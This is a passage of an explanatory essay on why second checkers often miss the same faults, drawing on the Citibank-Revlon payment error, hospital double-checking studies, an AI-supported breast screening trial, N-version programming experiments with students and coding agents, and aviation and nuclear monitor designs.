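In August 2020, Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It intended to send them $7.8 million in interest as part of a restructuring. Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the bank's software, Flexcube, could handle this only if staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to direct the principal (the amount borrowed) to an internal "wash account" to keep it from leaving the bank.

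According to a February 2021 ruling by Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan, Citibank required one person to enter the payment, a second to check it, and a third, more senior person to approve it. The first two worked for a contractor in India and the third for Citibank in the United States, which is more organisational separation than DO-178C requires for aircraft software whose failure would be most dangerous.

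To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, called "front", "fund" and "principal". The bank's manual explained this, but all three believed that the "principal" field was enough. The first person filled in only that field. The second found the entry he expected and passed the payment on, and the senior approver replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to the wash account.

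Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank. They were expecting to send interest to the lenders, and the warning did not give the amount, so they went ahead. Citibank sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money as well as the interest. It discovered the error the next day and recovered about $385 million, according to Midpage's *In re Citibank* (2022). Furman ruled that the remaining lenders could keep the rest, roughly $500 million, but an appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022.

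The control protected against theft because nobody could have sent the money alone, but nobody was trying to steal it. The three approvals provided little more protection against this error than one would have, because the approvers all held the same belief, and a fourth approver who shared it would have added none.

By the standard of the nuclear rule, none of Citibank's three authorised people was a qualified second person, because none of them could recognise the wrong entry. A bank could apply that standard by testing each approver on sample transactions, some of them wrong, before letting them approve real ones. The test would work only if whoever wrote the samples knew about all three fields.

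Another remedy would have been to show the total about to leave the bank on the final screen. The approvers compared the entry with their beliefs about how Flexcube worked. If they had seen the total, they could have compared it with the $7.8 million they meant to send. It was more than 100 times that amount, so they could have noticed the error without understanding Flexcube.

### Looking over a result or working it out again

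Hospital researchers distinguish "primed" checks from independent ones. In a primed check, a second person looks over the first person's answer, which may influence them. In an independent check, the second person repeats the work without seeing that answer.

Suppose a doctor orders 15 milligrams of a medicine per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 20 kilograms. The correct dose is 300 milligrams, but the first nurse makes an arithmetic error and prepares 200. In a primed check, she shows her colleague the syringe and says, "That's 200 for bed four, all right?" Her colleague may simply agree. In an independent check, he reads the order and the weight himself and calculates 300 before looking at the syringe.

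*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared medicine directly with the original order, and not look at the first nurse's verification until that comparison is finished. The review also repeats advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, that two people who check independently are unlikely to make the same mistake.

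That is reasonable for arithmetic errors, but not for every mistake. If someone weighed the child in pounds and wrote "44" in the box for kilograms, both nurses would correctly calculate 660 milligrams, more than twice the right dose. At Citibank, too, if the second person had entered the whole transaction again, he would probably have filled in the same single field, and the two entries would have matched. Experiments can measure how often people working separately make the same mistake.

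#### What happened on children's wards

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital and recorded how each check was done. A reviewer who didn't know how the checks had been done compared the observations with the patients' medical records to find errors.

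Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses followed the policy more than 93% of the time, but where it applied, double-checking had no significant association with errors. An audit that only counted the checks would have missed this. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely, which is disappointing for a procedure that took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses.

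The study provides little evidence about how well independent checks work, because 36 checks are too few to tell. It provides stronger evidence that a hospital can require double checks for years and get almost no independent ones. Nurses are busy, and showing a colleague the syringe is quicker than having him start again.

For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to double-check, and they did so for 416. Among these doses, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double check, and the errors were potentially less serious. Nurses may pay more attention when they ask for a check because something worries them. The nurses who ask for optional checks may also be more careful anyway. The researchers adjusted for other factors, but an observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

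#### Other evidence from hospitals

The wider evidence is also thin. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of a missed dose by 30%. But it also describes a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most comparisons in that review did not define independent checking or measure whether staff did it, so a hospital could not use them to choose between the two methods.

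*Opioid Room of Horrors* tested staff in a simulated room containing eight planted hazards and errors. Participants detected or avoided a median of six, but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% of participants did.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, is weak evidence for more double-checking. Units that double-checked the preparation of only the riskiest drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check had only 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking only the riskiest drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so the units may have differed in how readily they noticed and reported errors.

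### A machine takes over part of a second reading

Breast screening provides a much stronger test of a second check, and part of that test involved a machine. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an estimate that a second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people screened. But it nearly doubles the work, and many countries are short of radiologists.

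#### How the Swedish trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

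The radiologists could also see every score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on the suspicious areas, though they first read the images without these marks. A person still read every mammogram, but for about nine women in ten, the program replaced the second human reading with a score and also influenced the first.

In both groups, the second radiologist could see what the first had concluded, as is normal in that region. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* describes the standard readings as independent, but in the hospital researchers' terms they were primed. The trial therefore compared AI support with ordinary practice, not with two radiologists reading independently.

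#### What it found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening, the recalls for further tests and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the most important results, the interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. The table combines the two papers and counts false positives as recalls minus cancers detected.

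| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
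| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI support if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. There were 12% fewer with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI support passed the test because the whole interval was within the 20% limit, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

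AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Interval cancers should have fallen much more if most of the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years. Many of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found, or that might never have caused harm. Earlier treatment may still help many of these women, but finding out how many will require longer follow-up.

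#### Whether the program misses what radiologists miss

Earlier studies of the same version of the program suggest that it tends to miss the same cancers as radiologists do. Lång and colleagues report that it gave the top score to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found. The two percentages would be similar if the program's misses were independent of the radiologists'.

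Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because no reader can detect a cancer that starts growing after the screening. Still, 45% is far more than the roughly 10% that would get the top score by chance. A checker can be useful even if it misses many of the same errors as the author.

Because the radiologists in MASAI saw the program's scores, the trial can't measure how much of the benefit came from the program finding cancers they had overlooked. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI result. A high AI score could send an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement outperformed conventional double reading.

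#### Why researchers could test it

Breast screening is unusually easy to test because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer. Follow-up also reveals many of the cancers that screening missed, while software reviews have no comparable follow-up.

The trial also had to be large, because fewer than two women in 1,000 develop an interval cancer. The researchers calculated that they needed about 100,000 participants for an 80% chance of showing that AI support stayed within the 20% limit. Sweden routinely screens that many women, but an aircraft manufacturer doesn't write 100,000 similar flight-control programs, and giving half of them a lighter review would be hard to justify.

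Even within breast screening, the result comes from only one country, one make of X-ray machine and one version of one program, with mostly experienced radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on British mammograms. When the researchers connected it to working clinics, they had to adjust the score at which it raised an alarm because the incoming images differed from the earlier ones.

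According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a literature review, AI is well supported as a second reader in programmes that test it locally, but not as a replacement for the radiologist. Gommers similarly told reporters that the Swedish trial does not support replacing health professionals.

A software team could copy the Swedish trial's method by seeding many programs with faults, letting a model decide which programs need a second human reviewer, and counting the faults that go undetected. Reproducing the result would be harder. The team would have to rely on planted faults, whereas the Swedish researchers could wait for real cancers to appear. The trial also doesn't show how AI would cope with a programmer who hides a fault on purpose, because nobody was trying to hide the cancers.

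### Two people to confirm a machine's identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. They must be "natural persons", meaning human beings, so a second AI system can't take the place of either of them.

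The rule does not cover systems used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with her own photograph. It also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the two-person requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. This second exception could matter a great deal, because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of remote identification.

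The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it to 2 December 2027.

Suppose a stadium's cameras identify a visitor as banned. Two staff members must each compare his face with the photograph on file before anyone turns him away. The explanatory text at the start of the Act says that they may work for the same organisation, that one may be the system's operator, and that automatic log entries could be enough to record their separate checks. Like a signed software review, such a log can't show how carefully either person checked.

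In Article 14(5), "separately" means that the two people work apart from each other. Both still start from the match the system proposed, so in the hospital researchers' terms both checks are primed. Although Article 14(5) does not require it, the stadium could reduce this influence by showing each employee several similar photographs, without marking the one the system chose, and asking which of them, if any, shows the visitor.

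## Whether separate checkers miss the same faults

A second checker adds less than its own miss rate suggests when it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Citibank's three approvers shared one wrong belief about a payment form, and the Swedish screening program tended to miss the cancers that radiologists had missed. A short formula gives the size of this loss, and several experiments with computer programs have measured it.

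### The chance that both checkers miss

Two checkers who each miss 10% of faults would both miss only 1% if their misses were independent. Suppose instead that every checker misses the same 5% of faults, perhaps because those faults depend on a sentence that everyone misreads, and that each checker independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each checker still misses about 10% overall, but both miss the shared 5% and about 0.3% of the rest, or about 5.3% of all faults. Adding the second checker roughly halves the number of undetected faults, whereas full independence would have cut it by nine-tenths. A third such checker would reduce the share only to 5.01%, and no number of checkers could reduce it below 5%.

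Real faults don't divide so neatly, but the same reasoning works for any mixture. Let a be the chance that checker A misses a particular fault, and b the chance that checker B misses it. If they work separately, the chance that both miss that fault is a × b. Averaging over all the faults that the work might contain gives:

P(both miss) = average of (a × b) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

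The covariance is defined as the average of a × b minus the product of the two averages, so the last step only rearranges the terms. It is positive if faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. In the example, the product of the averages is 1% and the covariance adds about 4.3 percentage points.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) derives this result for any two ways of finding faults, such as testing a program and reading its code. The derivation assumes that the two procedures do not influence each other on any given fault. A nurse who shows her colleague the syringe breaks that assumption and makes it even more likely that both will miss the same error.

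If a team applies the same method twice, a and b are equal, and the covariance becomes the variance of a, which is never negative. Repeating a method therefore never does better than multiplication predicts, and does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. The faults left after a first round of testing are mostly ones that this kind of testing is bad at finding, so a second round of the same testing finds fewer. Littlewood and colleagues recommend switching to a different method at that point.

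### Why programmers who never meet fail together

The theory grew out of N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the programs at once and uses the majority answer. Supporters expected teams that worked separately to make different mistakes, so that when one program gave a wrong answer, the others could outvote it.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this can fail even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. A flight-control program, for example, probably has more trouble with a landing in turbulent wind than with level flight in calm air. For each input, let θ be the share of all programmers whose programs would get it wrong. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over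 the inputs gives:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if θ is the same for every input that occurs in use. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely for a real problem. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

Voting can make a wrong answer more likely. If a fraction θ of programmers would get an input wrong, Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives the probability that a random trio of programs will vote for the wrong answer as 3θ² − 2θ³. Voting therefore reduces a 10% chance of error to 2.8%, but it raises a 60% chance to 65%, because the faulty programs usually outvote the correct ones.

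Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that what one team finds hard may be easy for the other. Suppose half of a program's faults concern boundaries and half concern units of measurement. Checker A misses 2% of the boundary faults and 18% of the unit faults, while checker B, using another method, misses 18% of the boundary faults and 2% of the unit faults. Each misses 10% of all faults, but they both miss only 0.36%, about a third of the 1% that independence predicts.

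Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* gives a similar model for hardware, which also allows better results than independent failures would give. Littlewood and colleagues admit that programs written by different methods may seldom achieve this in practice. They think it is more likely in fault-finding, where people already choose methods that suit different kinds of fault.

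### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read a set of radar points, test 15 mostly geometrical conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other.

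Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program because a common set might have filtered out the faults the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 results from each run with those of a trusted 28th program. They counted any discrepancy or crash as a failure.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed, and on two of those inputs, eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent repeat, calculates that two or more programs would have failed on only about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent.

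Some pairs of programs overlapped much more. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed every time it did. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so if their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, one condition depends on whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

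Knight and Leveson thought the shared faults came from subtle misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic. They did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after problems in an earlier experiment. Their explanation suggests that clearer requirements alone may not prevent shared failures.

### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment over the next few years. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

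The critics thought that students working without a prescribed method had written poor programs, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, much less often than those of the critics' own programs that had comparable published figures. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience also wrote a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student who had none. This is a good answer to the charge of poor quality, but it leaves open whether professionals would share fewer faults. Knight and Leveson agree that using students limits all the university experiments.

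Avizienis's group also reported that its own six-program experiment had found very few identical faults. But counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and programs that share a fault don't always fail together. In the 1986 experiment, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, yet this fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 other programs tested for independence and also rejected it.

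Another critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when a majority of programs make the same error, so Knight and Leveson should not have counted cases in which the programs were wrong in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has also failed. Which view is right depends on what the system can do when its programs disagree. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed, so the main danger was that both would make the same mistake. A missile-defence system can't simply stop, so disagreement is also a failure there. Knight and Leveson also recounted the votes for each result separately, as a critic had suggested, and the outcome did not change.

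Neither side's evidence shows that voting is useless. In the reply, the average failure rate falls from roughly 700 in a million for single programs to about 40 in a million for groups of three. That is a large improvement, but multiplying the individual programs' failure rates would have predicted about one in a million.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They combined five agent systems with 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

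| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per voting trio | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

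On average, the agents' programs failed less often than the students'. But voting trios of the agents' programs failed about three times as often as trios of the students', because so many of the agents' programs shared one fault.

Of the 21 programs that failed, 16 appear to have failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues don't state this number, but they report how many pairs of programs had identical failures, and no other grouping fits their counts. The 16 include programs in all three languages.

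Most of the shared failures came from conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

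Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems right for two conditions about angles, where the wording allowed two calculations whose results differ slightly when a computer rounds its numbers. The explanation is less convincing for the circles, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one correct answer. The programmers seem to have got the geometry wrong there, as in 1986.

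#### Changing the agent or the language

Using a different agent or language helped only a little. The table covers all 210 pairs of the 21 programs that had failures. The same-language figures are the totals minus the mixed-language figures.

| The two programs came from | Pairs | Pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the same agent | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| different agents | 158 | 87 (55%) |
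| the same language | 64 | 40 (63%) |
| different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |

Different agents' models may share training text, and writing a program in Rust instead of Pascal doesn't correct a mistaken idea about circles. But the choice of agent mattered, because none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. The experiment had only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so it can't show how consistent that advantage is.

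The overall comparison, 429 shared failures against an expected 115, understates the dependence between programs. One very poor program failed 10,469 times, so it would often fail alongside others by chance, and this accounts for roughly 85 of the expected 115. Among the Rust programs alone, about 5 shared failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, but there were 419. Shape of Code gives slightly different counts for each language but finds the same pattern.

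#### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible trios. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Voting reduces failures, but much of the reduction comes from outvoting the one very poor program, which accounts for more than half of the average failure rate of single programs. Voting helps much less with the circle fault, because any trio in which two programs share it will fail on the inputs that trigger the fault.

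A user would do better with one of the 27 programs that never failed than with an average trio, but voting protects a user who can't tell which programs those are. All 48 programs had passed their acceptance tests. A program that fails on about 400 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so those tests could rarely distinguish a perfect program from one with the circle fault.

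### A more general test of generated code

Both experiments used one small problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a method that works across many problems and applies it to 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages, following three styles of instruction.

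The method compares two programs at a time. If one fails F tests out of T and the other fails G, they should share F × G / T failures on average, assuming their failures are independent. For example, two programs that each fail three tests out of ten should share 0.9 failures on average. If they share all three, the excess is 2.1. Dividing this by 0.7, the standard deviation under independence, gives a score of 3. Independent failures would give a score near zero.

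The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Failures probably do overlap more on edge cases, as Nogueira and colleagues conclude, but the scores exaggerate the difference because they also depend on the number of tests. Two programs with identical failures score 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on twenty. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases. After adjusting for the number of tests, the correlation rises only from roughly 0.7 to roughly 0.8.

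The calculation treats every test as equally hard, which Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation. Some of the overlap therefore comes from hard tests rather than from anything specific to language models. But Eckhardt and Lee described this same mechanism, and the overlap it produces reduces the value of a second program as much as overlap from any other cause.

To measure the practical effect, the researchers compared the improvement from voting with the improvement that independence would have allowed:

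| Programs voting | Share of the possible gain, all from one model | Share of the possible gain, from different models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 27% | 44% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |

Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and changing the instructions made almost no difference. Overall, voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. These figures exclude programs that failed three basic tests.

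No combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, solved 98% of the problems by this measure, while the best pair solved 97%. A weaker program can outvote a stronger one, so a team that already knows which model is best may gain nothing by adding others.

The researchers also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared one mistake. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs can therefore share a misunderstanding even when their test failures differ.

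The study left out the largest models because of cost, and it excluded problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. The percentages could be quite different for newer models or for ordinary software. The study also measured faults in programs the models wrote, and the faults a model misses when reviewing another's program may differ from those it would introduce itself.

### How engineers allow for shared failures

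Engineers can't wait for perfect measurements, so they build an allowance for shared failures into their calculations. IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety systems, uses a common-cause factor, written β. This is the share of a component's failures that would also disable its backup. If each of two components fails with probability p when needed, then approximately:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

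Suppose two pressure sensors each fail to respond 1% of the time, and 5% of those failures have a shared cause that disables both (β = 5%). Both sensors then fail from a shared cause 0.05% of the time and by coincidence about 0.009% of the time. The total is about 0.06%, six times what it would be if all failures were independent. Because most of the total comes from shared causes, halving each sensor's failure rate would roughly halve it, rather than cut it by three-quarters as it would if all failures were independent.

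Engineers estimate β by scoring the design, for example on whether the sensors have separate cables and use different technology. Typical values run from about 0.5% to 10%. In the standard, these values are meant for hardware, and the two experiments suggest that they would often be too low for software. Groups of three programs that voted on the answer failed about 6% as often as single programs in the 1986 experiment, and 34% as often in the 2026 one.

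For human checkers, nuclear engineers use formulas from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. An analyst first estimates the chance that the second person would make the error if working alone, then judges how closely that person's work depends on the first person's. From these, a formula gives the chance that the second person fails after the first one has.

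Suppose an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position 1% of the time, and a checker working alone would miss this 1% of the time:

| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses the error | With N = 1% | Error occurs and the checker misses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
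| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

The formula for low dependence is equivalent to a 1-in-20 chance that the checker repeats the operator's mistake and a 19-in-20 chance that the checker works independently. Even a checker who never made an error when working alone would therefore miss 5% of the operator's errors. With high dependence, the same checker would miss half of them. In that case, training the checker to be more careful does little, but separating the two people, as the Energy Department's guide recommends, should help more.

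Swain and Guttmann chose these levels largely by judgement, so the difference between 6% and 5% means little. The levels are still useful because they stop an analyst from multiplying two small error rates and claiming a combined rate of one in ten thousand without considering how the two people work. In the example where 5% of faults defeat everyone, a checker misses 53% of the faults that the other checker missed, which is close to high dependence.

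### Measuring the overlap directly

For the most critical systems, experiments can't settle how much allowance to make for shared faults. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer might claim to meet this with two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours, because if the failures are independent, multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in ten billion hours. Observing the system for long enough to confirm that rate would take more than a million years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it are too weak. One alternative is a second program so simple that it may contain no faults.

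Reviews of ordinary software miss faults often enough for a team to measure the overlap. The team could plant 200 faults, have two checkers look for them separately, and record which ones each checker misses. Suppose each misses 20, and eight of those are the same faults. Multiplying the two miss rates would predict that both checkers miss only two faults, or 1%, but they both missed eight, or 4%. The second checker is still well worth having because it reduces the undetected faults from 20 to eight, but the team should plan on 4% of faults getting past both checkers.

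Even 4% may be too low for real faults. Whoever plants a fault knows it is a fault, so the planted set probably leaves out mistakes that nobody on the team would recognise.

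## Automated checks that work by a different method

If two checkers miss the same faults because they work the same way, one remedy is to make the second check work differently. Engineers already trust some machines to provide this kind of check. Computers on airliners monitor other computers, simple circuits back up complicated software in nuclear plants, and small programs check proofs written by larger programs.

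### Command and monitor channels

When the pilot of an Airbus A330 moves the sidestick, a flight-control computer calculates how far to move the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Each flight-control computer has two channels with separate processors and memory. The command channel calculates the order and sends it to the elevators. The monitor channel calculates the order separately and compares the two results.

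Two healthy channels rarely agree exactly because they read the sensors at slightly different moments, so the comparison has to tolerate small or brief differences. Suppose the computer disconnects itself when the channels differ by more than one degree for more than a tenth of a second. If the command channel orders 4.0 degrees and the monitor calculates 4.2, nothing happens. If the command channel orders 9 degrees and the monitor calculates 4 for longer than the time limit, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. This works without identifying which channel was wrong, but the aircraft needs a spare computer.

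Different teams wrote the software for the two channels. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) report that Airbus's flight-control systems have had massive use in service, apparently without a critical failure where the design used such diversity. They add that such a record does not easily show how reliable a particular system is.

The two channels still share a functional specification, the sensors that supply their data, and the rules for filtering that data. On 7 October 2008, an A330 near Learmonth, Australia, suddenly pitched down, injuring more than 100 people. Its computers had received false spikes in the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Littlewood and Rushby blame a poor spike-rejection algorithm that had no diverse backup. Comparing the channels gave no protection against this fault because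 they shared the algorithm.

### ARP4754's two kinds of independence

ARP4754, SAE's guideline for developing aircraft systems, distinguishes two ways that parts of an aircraft can be independent. Functional independence means the parts perform different functions, so one mistaken requirement is less likely to affect both. Item development independence means the hardware or software items themselves are different, so they are less likely to contain the same design or coding error.

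The A330's two channels have some item development independence, but they calculate the same thing. Wheel brakes and thrust reversers are functionally independent because they slow an aircraft after landing in different ways and have separate requirements.

Suppose two companies each build an altitude warning from the requirement "on above 10,000 feet". If one company's programmer mistakenly includes 10,000 itself, comparing the two warnings at that altitude exposes the error. But if the requirement is wrong and pilots need the warning from 8,000 feet, both warnings stay off at 9,000 and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. If the warning is meant to alert pilots to thin air, a device that measures oxygen pressure in the cabin could still do so, because its requirement does not come from the 10,000-foot rule.

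A good monitor can also reduce the work required on the part it monitors. According to Littlewood and Rushby, ARP4754 suggests that a Level A system can consist of a Level C operational channel and a Level A monitor. DO-178C lets developers do most of the checking of their own Level C software. So aviation already accepts less separation between the people who write a complicated program and those who check it, if a simpler program developed under the strictest process can catch its failures in flight.

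### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby explain why such a pair can be more trustworthy than two complicated programs. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required it to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software, so an engineer might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

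Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that B is not perfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The pair fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. They can then multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect, because A's failure on one demand provides no information about whether B has a flaw.

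This is why coincident failures don't undermine the argument. Two fallible programs tend to fail on the same hard demands, but perfection is a property of B as a whole. If B is perfect, it handles every demand correctly, however hard.

The multiplication assumes that the two probabilities are known. In practice, assessors have to estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the reactor needs, an assessor should also worry about B, whose developers may have started from the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assume that in such a case the system always fails:

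P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates if there is no common fault. The formula depends on C being large enough to account for every link between the two estimates.

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, P_A is 1 in 1,000 and P_B is 1 in 100. P_A times P_B is also 1 in 100,000, and adding C gives a bound of about 1 in 50,000. This is 50 times better than channel A alone, even though the assessors are only 99% sure that B is perfect. Further work on B brings little benefit. If they became 99.99% sure, the bound would improve only to about 1 in 99,000, because C would account for nearly all of it.

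### Why perfection is hard to justify

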